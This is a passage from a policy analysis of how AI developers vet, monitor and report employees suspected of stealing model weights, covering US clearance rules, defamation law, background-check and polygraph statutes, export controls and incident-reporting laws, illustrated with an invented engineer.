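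There are good reasons to keep the details from an employer, since a file can contain medical history, family debts and the names of people who spoke in confidence. According to the contractor rule, the Privacy Act lets the government withhold material even from the employee if it would identify a source who was promised confidentiality. The employer also usually does not need the details. If the only question is whether Dana may see classified documents, it is enough for the employer to know that Dana is not eligible.

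A status of "not eligible" would be much less decisive for an AI developer, which would have to decide whether Dana should have access to the weights. The government's decision does not cover that. Her status would be the same whether she had unpaid taxes, a history of drug use or a friend who was a foreign intelligence officer. The developer would remove many harmless people if it treated every lost clearance as a sign of espionage, though it could miss someone dangerous by ignoring lost clearances altogether.

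### When the employee leaves before a decision

In the earlier example, DCSA's file on Dana contained nothing that had caused concern. Suppose instead that her old employer had filed an incident report about the start-up, and that she left for the AI developer a month later, before an adjudicator had decided the matter. Her departure would normally stop the review. DCSA calls this status "loss of jurisdiction", because Dana no longer has a sponsor or a need for access, and the government no longer has a basis for deciding her eligibility.

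For contractors, this rule comes from a Defense Department directive. As the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) quotes it in one of its cases, action stops when the applicant no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, the government has issued a decision, or the government has suspended the person's clearance and the person has asked in writing for the case to continue. The last exception helps an employee who wants to clear their name, but an employee with something to hide has good reason to let the case end.

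ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Incident Reports Explained* (2026) describes loss of jurisdiction as an administrative pause. It is not a finding against the person. Some people leave a job without knowing that an incident report exists and find out when their next employer cannot bring them on to classified work. Loss of jurisdiction can also have a more routine cause. If DCSA asks for a new SF-86 and does not get it within 30 days, it changes the person's eligibility to loss of jurisdiction and all access must stop.

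A second defence contractor would therefore have some warning about Dana, because its security officer would see the status in DISS. Mondaq's *What Is the Impact a Loss of Jurisdiction Can Have*, an article on clearance law, describes the status as a flag that shows prospective employers there is an unresolved concern. A new sponsor can restart the case. But the AI developer is hiring Dana for commercial work that needs no clearance, so it has no reason to sponsor her or look her up. The report stays unresolved in a government database while she starts work on the systems that hold the weights.

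FEDCAS's *Due Process Denied* quotes an April 2014 recommendation by the Defense Department's inspector general that adjudicators finish substantiated misconduct cases even after a contractor has dismissed the employee. This would give innocent employees a chance to clear their names and produce a decision about guilty ones, but it would also require adjudicators to spend time on people who may never apply for cleared work again. More than a decade later, ClearanceJobs still describes reviews that stop when the employee leaves. Finishing them would help the AI developer only if someone were allowed to tell it the result.

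### Why contractors can report without being sued for defamation

An employer that reports an employee to the government may end that person's career, and may be sued if the report is wrong. The leading case involved Philco, an electronics company that signed a defence contract in December 1961. In the summer of 1962, a disgruntled former employee accused two colleagues with security clearances, Leo Becker and James Taglia, of mishandling classified information. Philco investigated, told both men about the accusation and let them respond. It then reported the matter to the Defense Department, which suspended their clearances. They lost their jobs in January 1963 and sued Philco for libel.

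A federal appeals court ruled against them. In *Becker v. Philco Corporation*, Judge Bryan (1967) assumed for the sake of argument that the report was false. He also accepted the men's claim that it was a shortened version of an internal memo that had originally cleared them. Philco still won because its contract required it to report every suspected compromise and left it no discretion. Bryan thought a company carrying out that duty should have the same absolute immunity as a federal official. He also gave weight to the fact that Philco had sent the report confidentially, within the government. He noted that his decision did not prevent the men from seeking their jobs or lost wages by other means.

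The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented in *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967). He considered the immunity unjustified and objected that it came at the individual's expense. He also pointed out that the Secretary of Defense had never tried to protect contractors from defamation suits. But the current contractor rule cites *Becker* and states that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports the rule or its contracts require.

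This protection covers only reports that a contractor is required to make. In *Becker*, it covered accusations of every quality, "perhaps encompassing even rumors", because Philco had to report them all. The current rule forbids contractors to report rumours about cleared staff, so a company that passed one on would have a weaker claim to immunity. The protection does not cover a voluntary warning to the FBI about an uncleared engineer or a warning to another company, although other laws may protect some of those reports. *Becker* also does not bind courts in California, where many AI developers are based, because it comes from the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states.

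A later case involved answers to questions rather than a report. Kolakowski applied for a job at the FBI and signed a form allowing his former employers to release information about him. FBI agents interviewed three of his former supervisors at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, and he sued over what the supervisors allegedly said. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *No Defamation Liability for Statements Made to FBI During Background Check* reports that their statements did not give rise to liability. If Dana later applied for a government post, a manager at the AI developer might have similar protection when answering an investigator's questions about her, at least if she had signed a release.

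### How far the system reaches AI developers

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets out the contractor rule, which protects classified information that the government gives to contractors or that they develop for it. Model weights are not classified merely because they are valuable or dangerous. A developer could therefore have a facility clearance for a government project while the team that handles its most capable commercial model works entirely outside the clearance system. The number of cleared staff depends on how much classified work the company does and has little to do with how many people can access the weights.

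Under the contractor rule, three engineers who did exactly the same thing could therefore be in quite different positions:

| | Cleared employee | Uncleared employee of a cleared company | Employee of a company without a facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government vetting | Investigation, then continuous vetting | None | None |
| Adverse information | Company must report it to the overseeing agency | No duty | No duty |
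| Possible espionage at the company | Company must report it to the FBI | Company must report it to the FBI | No duty |
| Protection from defamation suits | Covers required reports | Covers a required report to the FBI | None |

The duty to report possible espionage has the widest reach, because its wording covers any of the contractor's locations and does not mention clearances. A developer with a facility clearance might have to tell the FBI if a foreign service appeared to be recruiting an uncleared engineer. Its lawyers could object that the whole rule exists to protect classified information, and that stealing a commercial model for a start-up is not espionage in the rule's sense. Given the wording, the FBI has the stronger argument when a foreign government may be involved, but a much weaker one when the theft is for private gain.

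A company's duty to report adverse information about a cleared engineer can end while the engineer still works there. The duty covers staff whom the government has found eligible for access, and DCSA tells companies to keep reviewing who needs a clearance and to reduce the number whenever possible. An engineer who moved permanently from a classified government project to the team training the next commercial model might therefore lose the clearance. The company would then have no duty under the rule to report new adverse information about someone who could open the files that foreign governments most want.

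Many others are excluded because only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance. In rare circumstances a non-citizen can get a limited access authorisation, which allows access to some classified information. In a report on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, the Institute for Law & AI found that citizenship rules exclude a significant portion of the AI experts working in America. Ding, Alfozan and Li were foreign nationals and could not have held ordinary clearances, so the system would normally have had no clearance file on them to share.

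A developer could not close these gaps by asking the government to clear everyone who works with its weights, because only people whose jobs need classified access can be sponsored for clearance. Directive 4 also recognises "sensitive positions", whose holders could damage national security without seeing anything classified, and contractors can hold them. But the position must be in a government agency or support one, so a job building a commercial chatbot does not qualify. This is a practical obstacle to reaching the highest security level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme, which calls for government clearance or equivalent vetting.

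Even if the government agreed to sponsor these teams, clearing them would be slow. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes six months to more than a year. It adds that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or deter people, especially in Silicon Valley. A developer that wants to vet an engineer for a training run a month away will have to do so without a clearance.

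## How may an AI developer vet and monitor its own staff?

Most people who work on commercial models have no clearance file, so their employer has to rely on what a private company can lawfully find out. It can check people before and after hiring them, and arrange the work so that one dishonest person cannot do much damage. Checks before hiring cannot find misconduct that starts later. A jury convicted Ding of thefts that began about three years after Google hired him in 2019.

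### Checking people and limiting access

Pre-hire screening usually means confirming an applicant's identity, right to work, degrees and past jobs, and checking for criminal convictions. For a sensitive job, the employer might also interview referees and ask about outside businesses. If the developer had asked Dana, the engineer in the invented case, about outside roles when she applied, she might have declared her work for the start-up. If she had lied, the company would have had firm grounds to act later.

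Once an employee starts work, activity logs record which files she opens, copies or sends. As Ding's case showed, a developer also needs people or software to read the logs.

Under two-person approval, nobody can move or open the weights until a colleague agrees. If one engineer in a thousand secretly worked for a foreign service, the chance that two engineers picked at random both did would be about one in a million. The real protection is weaker, because an honest colleague may approve a request without checking it. For example, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building simply because Ding asked.

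To protect know-how, a developer has to divide research into compartments and tell people only what their work requires. This slows research down, since engineers often solve problems by hearing what another team has tried.

### What the developers say they do

Anthropic says in its Risk Report of February 2026 that a second employee must approve requests for access to its model weights, and that network limits slow any large transfer out of sensitive systems. It also says that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, and that staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Software looks for suspicious patterns in the combined logs.

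Anthropic's plans from October 2024, listed on its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026), included several internal clearance levels, compartments, a structured insider-threat programme, regular sweeps for listening devices, and decoy files made to look like model weights. The company called the plans non-binding but said that many of the measures were already in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, describes a planned "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is about the company's later report, notes that in August offline monitoring, which examines activity after the event, still did not cover all employees or all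 use of sensitive computer clusters.

An incident disclosed in that August report involved contractors, who are insiders under CISA's definition. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. The improper access lasted several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights. As in Ding's case, the company acted quickly once someone outside had alerted it.

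Most of the detail about OpenAI comes from the press. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (July 2025) summarised a Financial Times report on what the company calls "information tenting". OpenAI had reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive work and restricted where they could discuss it. It had also installed fingerprint readers and required approval before its computers could connect to the outside internet. More recently, Mint reported that OpenAI has a security team with experience of insider risk. In training sessions, the company warns staff about strangers who offer money, start a romance or make friends at a playground in order to ask about work. An outsider can't learn from these reports which kinds of insider OpenAI expects its controls to stop.

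Google staff have received similar warnings, according to Mint. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied security to RAND's scale. It recommended about SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks, and SL3, the first level that covers insiders, for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework could therefore recommend special protection for a dangerous model without recommending defences against Google's own staff.

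### Which insiders Anthropic's protections cover

Anthropic's strongest protections in force in February 2026 were called ASL-3, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. An early version of Anthropic's policy expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from what these protections had to withstand. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

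The main text of the policy no longer contains that exclusion. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed the wording about insiders along with the fixed lists of required controls, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls "overly rigid". The position did not change in practice, because the Risk Report published that month still put sophisticated insiders "out of scope for ASL-3". Anthropic explained that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. In version 3.4, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but does not restate whom they exclude.

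The February report's use of "sophisticated" is misleading because it covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Dana would qualify through her job alone, even with no espionage training and a clumsy plan. The exclusion therefore covers most of the employees best placed to steal the weights.

The second approver and the transfer limits apply to these employees too, and might well stop one who acts alone, but Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against them. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry should be able to show that even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

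### Matching the scrutiny to the access

A developer could investigate everyone as if they handled the weights, but this would be expensive and intrusive, and most staff could do little damage. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export controls published in July 2026, proposes three grades of vetting for foreign staff instead:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people.
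- Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face questions about their ties to certain countries.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The developer would judge them on factors borrowed from the government's clearance guidelines, such as foreign influence and financial trouble.

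The questions in the middle grade come from the rules on exporting military technology. They concern "substantive contacts" with a country, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. These contacts are a better test than nationality, but an engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A developer that treats those calls as a warning sign brings nationality back into the decision.

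*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter scheme that covers all staff, American or foreign, and gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a preliminary draft, and the Anthropic and OpenAI security staff thanked in it have not necessarily endorsed it.

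| Sensitivity level | Screening | What the employee agrees to | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (level 1 is ordinary corporate access) | A "Private SF-86" questionnaire; at level 1, repeat screening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| 3 | The same questionnaire | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | More than levels 1 and 2 |
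| 4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees | Also to work under two-person approval and give notice of travel | More than level 3 |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | As level 4, with repeat screening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems |

The Private SF-86 imitates the government's clearance form, but the employer can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. At level 3 or above, Dana would have had to declare her foreign contacts and get approval for her second job. The employer would also repeat its checks far more often than the government, which updates its own every five years.

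Thiergart and colleagues also limit what a vetted person can do alone. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a level 5 custodian. Two authorised people must always be present in the secure rooms, and anyone below level 5 needs an escort there. Even an employee who passed every check would need help or a careless colleague to take the weights.

They emphasize these rules so heavily partly because they doubt private vetting, which they call "inherently limited". They leave open whether it can ever be enough at SL5 without government help. For a developer on its own, the two-person rules are probably the better investment, since they work against a spy whom nobody suspects.

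### Background checks by outside firms

If a developer in California hires a specialist firm to examine a candidate's foreign ties, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) will usually apply. The Act covers reports by outside agencies on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Before ordering such a report for an ordinary hiring decision, the developer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report.

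Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. As quoted by Just Security, he argued that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". If the candidate works for a foreign intelligence service, the report would show that service what the assessors had noticed and missed.

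The text of the act supports part of this. It does not forbid the check, but it bars an outside agency from doing it secretly in routine hiring, so an agency that insists on secrecy will have to turn the work down. But the notice and consent rules do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing or misconduct. Once the colleague had reported Dana's undeclared role, her employer could have hired investigators without asking her. The exception would not cover a candidate who merely has a cousin in a foreign ministry, because the candidate has done nothing wrong.

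The act also restricts employers less when they do the work themselves. A developer's own analysts can study a candidate's publications, company directorships and public posts without following the rules for outside agencies. If they collect certain public records, such as convictions or court judgments, they must normally give the candidate a copy. Large developers can afford to employ such analysts, but a start-up with 50 employees probably cannot. Lyons's point therefore holds for smaller companies, which would need outside firms, but less so for companies the size of Google.

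Just Security suggests that Congress override ICRAA and similar state laws for a few sensitive AI jobs. This would only partly free developers from such rules, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes similar duties nationwide. An employer that buys a background report from an outside agency must tell the candidate in a separate document and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. Congress made an exception for national security investigations, but only federal agencies can use it.

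Like the Californian act, the FCRA has separate rules for suspected misconduct. An employer can hire an outside investigator to look into suspected misconduct at work, or a suspected breach of its existing written policies, without the usual notice and consent. If it then disciplines or dismisses the employee, it must give them a summary of the findings but need not name the sources. A developer with a clear written rule on outside jobs would therefore be in a stronger position to investigate Dana than one without.

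### National origin and citizenship

Developers generally cannot guard against espionage by hiring only people born in America. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin in hiring, dismissal or conditions of work, and Californian law contains a similar ban. The federal act exempts jobs that carry a national security requirement under a statute or a presidential order, but a job on a commercial chatbot ordinarily has no such requirement. Denying a Chinese-born American access to the model weights because of her birthplace would expose the developer to a lawsuit, even if it sincerely feared espionage.

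The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to prefer one citizenship status over another when they hire or dismiss people, but it protects only some groups, including US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Someone on a temporary work visa has no claim under the citizenship rule, though the ban on national-origin discrimination still applies to them. An employer may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not because of its own worry about spies.

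The safest course is to ask everyone with the same access the same questions. The developer can ask all staff entrusted with its model weights about foreign employers, undeclared income and contact with foreign officials, and act on the answers. Questioning only the Chinese staff carries a much greater legal risk. It is also poor security, since it would miss an American with large debts who is being paid by someone abroad.

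AI developers would lose a lot of talent if they banned foreign staff. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States, as of July 2023, were born or educated abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These figures measure birthplace and education, so they include many people who are now American citizens. The number of foreign nationals is smaller, and developers do not publish it.

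### Lie-detector tests

The intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen their staff, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. An AI developer therefore cannot use polygraphs to screen job applicants or for yearly tests of the staff responsible for its model weights.

The act has a narrow exception for employers investigating a specific loss or injury to their business, such as a theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property concerned, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion and explain it in writing beforehand. The employer cannot dismiss anyone based on the result alone. Dana's employer could not use the exception, because nothing suggested that a file had left the company. In California, an employer may not demand a test as a condition of employment,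 so even after a theft it could only ask the employee to take one.

The federal government can polygraph the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors as part of its own counterintelligence work, but not the staff of ordinary commercial companies. Developers probably lose little from this restriction, since scientists have long disputed how reliable polygraph screening is, and a false alarm can end an innocent engineer's career.

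### Deemed exports and the letter of June 2026

Export law, by contrast, sometimes requires an employer to treat people differently by nationality. Under the deemed-export rule, a developer may need a licence before a foreign engineer reads controlled technical information in its San Francisco office. The rule does not cover permanent residents. Alfozan was one, so a developer that relied on export compliance to catch foreign spies would not have examined him.

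Defence contractors and chip makers have had to comply with deemed-export rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan identifies the few tasks that need a licence, so that most foreign staff can work normally.

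A conventional plan controls access to stored files, which somebody can label in advance, but an AI model can generate controlled information in answer to a question, possibly without anyone expecting it. An engineer who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons could receive controlled information even if the model needs no licence. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The same logs would help an insider-threat team, but they would also give the company a very detailed record of how each employee thinks and works.

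If the employer does need a licence, it must apply separately for each person and submit a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work in the meantime. Exceptions are available to nationals of some partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals when the technology is military, so a developer may have to exclude them from certain weapons tests.

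On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two whole models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It told Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access.

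The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access. The decision covered only those two models, and the government could send another developer a similar letter about its next model. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. The administration has also offered to help developers vet their staff, which would let them keep more foreign employees at work.

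Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence however thoroughly the company had vetted them, because the requirement was not based on findings about individuals. Better vetting would have protected them only if the Commerce Department had agreed to accept it in place of a licence.

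## When does an AI developer report a suspected employee to the authorities or to another employer?

The contractor rules on reporting bind only companies with a facility clearance. An AI developer's other main reporting duties come from laws on AI accidents, computer security and investor protection, which apply once something has happened to a model or a computer system. If Dana, the engineer in the invented case, is hiding an advisory role but has copied nothing, her employer does not have to tell anyone else.

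Suppose instead that Dana copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private server. The company finds out a week later, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has used the copy to cause harm.

### State laws that require an injury

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Dana's theft has injured nobody, so the bill doesn't require the developer to report it.

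The act also sets a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt, so the deadline does not cover the theft of a dangerous model that nobody has used yet.

The act's rules on prevention are broader. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from transfer by "internal or external parties". The act does not require a developer to promise in its framework that it will report every theft of weights, but a developer that made this promise would have to keep it.

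New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same injury condition as California's law but a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

New York nearly had a much wider rule. The governor signed an earlier version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that, under that version, unauthorised access to weights could count as an incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the test as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". The theft of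 a model that can help with cyberattacks might well have met that test.

The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the amended act replaced this test with California's. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Matching California makes compliance simpler, and a narrow trigger spares the state many minor reports. But the change removed most of the law's value as a warning about stolen weights, because by the time a stolen model has injured someone, the thief has had time to make more copies.

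Neither state requires the developer to name a suspect. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. California's officials may pass a report to the federal government but do not have to.

### European, federal and securities rules

In Europe, a developer would probably have to report Dana's theft even though nobody had been hurt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must report a "serious cybersecurity breach" to the European AI Office within five days. The code gives the removal of model weights as an example of such a breach, which makes it hard for a lawyer to argue that the deadlines cover only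 harm in which the model itself was involved and that Dana merely copied a file.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the European report must contain, including a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The list does not include the suspect's name, although a detailed chain of events could identify someone on a small team. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, states that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which may reassure a company worried about liability.

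The closest American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in important sectors to report serious incidents to CISA once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

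CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would require a company to report a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in its systems, "regardless of cause". The incident must jeopardise information "without lawful authority". Dana's employer never authorised her to take a copy of the weights home, though her lawyers might argue that her permission to use them at work gave her lawful authority. The loss of an entire unreleased model would probably count as substantial. The rules would also cover any company that knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government, including developers that sell AI services to agencies. Businesses have complained about the proposal's scope, so CISA could still narrow the final rule.

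The developer would have 72 hours to report the incident, starting when it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. An investigator who accepts a signed statement that the files are gone, as Google's first investigator did with Ding, may never form that belief, in which case the 72 hours would not begin.

CIRCIA is also the only one of these laws that requires the company to identify the suspect. Under the U.S. Code, the company must include in its report any identifying information it has about "each actor reasonably believed to be responsible". CISA then has at most 24 hours to pass the report to other federal agencies that the president or a delegate chooses. If the FBI were one of them, it could have Dana's name within four days of the company concluding that she took the weights.

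Securities law, by contrast, protects investors. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four days of determining that it is material, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. These are business days, according to the SEC's form. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a flagship model might qualify, but a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, could reasonably decide that a smaller theft does not. The filing is public, so the thief can read it, although the attorney general can delay it on national security grounds. Developers whose shares are not publicly traded don't have this duty.

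| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Covers copied weights if no harm has followed? | Must the report name the suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | No | No |
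| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | No | No |
| EU code of practice | A "serious cybersecurity breach" | 5 days | European AI Office | Probably | No |
| CIRCIA (not final) | A "substantial loss of confidentiality" | 72 hours | CISA | Probably, if the final rule covers the developer | Yes, if known |
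| Securities rules | A cyber incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | SEC and the public | Only if the company is publicly traded and judges the theft material | No |

In late November 2026, a privately held developer with no government contracts could discover that an employee had copied its best model and have no duty under these American laws to tell anyone. CIRCIA could change that for some developers, but only for incidents on computer systems. Its definition doesn't easily cover an engineer who describes a training method to a rival over dinner, or a recorder hidden in a meeting room.

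### Going to the FBI by choice

American law does not generally require the victim of a crime to report it. Concealing a serious crime is a federal offence, but it requires an active step to hide the crime, not just silence. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of concealing a crime and obstructing a federal investigation. After hackers stole data about millions of users and drivers in 2016, he had arranged to pay them $100,000 under a programme meant for honest researchers and had them sign agreements stating falsely that they had taken no data. An AI developer may therefore dismiss Dana without calling the FBI, but it must not falsify records or mislead a regulator about what she did.

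The FBI can find out things that the developer cannot. It can get a warrant to search Dana's home and a court order for records from her bank or the company that runs her private server. It can check whether the start-up she advises already appears in its files. It can also arrest her if she is about to leave the country.

Once the company refers a case to the authorities, it can no longer control the timing. Prosecutors decide whether and when to charge anyone, and they can continue without the company's permission. Investigators may ask the company to say nothing to Dana while they gather evidence, even if her manager wants to remove her that day. If the company also sues her, a judge may pause the civil case until the criminal one is over.

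Publicity is another drawback of reporting to the authorities. If the employee is charged, customers, investors and potential thieves learn that someone got past the company's defences. At trial, the company's engineers may have to testify about the stolen material. Judges can seal the most sensitive documents but cannot keep the whole case secret.

The risk of a lawsuit from Dana is smaller than it may appear, because California protects reports to law enforcement unless the person making them knows they are false or is reckless about whether they are true. A company that sends the FBI its access logs and states what it does not know should be fairly safe. CIRCIA will add some protection for the reports it requires, because the U.S. Code bars lawsuits based solely on filing one. Companies can already report to CISA voluntarily. The updated form CISA released on 9 November has a question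 about whether an incident involved an insider threat, according to MeriTalk.

Dismissal is quicker and needs much less evidence. Most employees in California work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without proving misconduct, unless the reason is unlawful, such as national origin. The developer can close Dana's accounts, collect her laptop, remind her of her confidentiality agreement and have her out of the office within an hour. If the evidence is weak, dismissal may also be kinder to her than an FBI investigation.

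A referral mostly benefits others. If Dana works for a foreign intelligence service, her arrest protects every developer she might have joined next, while the company that reported her gets the bad publicity and pays the legal costs. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore report fewer cases than would be best for the industry. It does have its own reason to report a theft serious enough that it needs the FBI to trace the copy.

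### OpenAI's 2023 breach

A breach at OpenAI shows how a developer can decide to stay silent about a security incident, although the intruder in this case was not an employee. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

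OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI. According to the newspaper, they did not consider the breach a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

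The reason for not telling the public is common, since many breach-notification laws are about personal data. The reason for not telling the FBI is weaker, because the FBI is much better placed than a private company to determine whether a hacker works for a foreign government. Intelligence services sometimes use criminals and freelancers, and "no known ties" may mean only that the company had no means of finding any. OpenAI may have been right about this hacker, but nobody outside the company had a chance to check.

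Most of the laws in the table would still have let OpenAI decide whether to report the breach. The hacker took no weights and injured nobody, so neither state law would apply. The European code might apply if the AI Office considered the breach serious enough. Once CIRCIA is in force, it could require a report if stolen discussions of model design count as a substantial loss.

In 2026 OpenAI did refer Alfozan to the FBI. That case involved a named suspect and a physical device, so the two decisions do not by themselves show that the company's general policy has changed.

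### When the suspect applies to a rival

Suppose Dana copied nothing after all. Her employer dismisses her over the undeclared role and tells nobody. A month later, she applies to a rival developer. Her old employer cannot stop her, because California does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. When the rival's recruiter calls to ask about her, the old employer's personnel department confirms her job title and dates of employment.

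Many American employers give such answers about everyone, good or bad. A frank reference helps only the new employer, while the old one risks being sued by the former employee. Even a lawsuit that fails can cost the company more in legal fees than it would gain from being helpful. A uniform policy also prevents a manager from saying something careless, and if the company never praises anyone, a new employer can't infer anything from its silence about Dana.

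Defamation law gives employers more freedom than these policies suggest. To win a defamation case, Dana would have to show that her old employer made a false statement of fact about her to someone else. Truth is a complete defence. In California, a former employer also has a qualified privilege when it answers a prospective employer's request about an applicant's job performance or qualifications. The privilege protects even a wrong answer, as long as the employer relied on credible evidence and acted without malice. Malice here includes having no reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

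The wording therefore matters. An employer can use public company records and its own files to prove the statement "We dismissed Dana for failing to declare an advisory role with another company." "We think Dana is a spy" goes far beyond that evidence, and a court might find that the employer had no reasonable grounds for it. California's statute also expressly allows a former employer to say whether it would rehire the person. Answering "no" would alert the rival without revealing whether the problem was dishonesty, quarrelling or slow work.

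These protections depend on someone asking the former employer for information. California's labour code makes it a crime to use a misrepresentation to keep a dismissed employee from getting work, and the employee can sue for three times the damages. An employer may give a truthful reason for a dismissal on request. If it volunteers the reason, that counts as initial evidence of a violation, which the employer must then rebut. If Dana's old security chief heard where she was going and phoned the rival to warn it, her old company would be in a worse legal position than if the rival had called to ask why she was dismissed.

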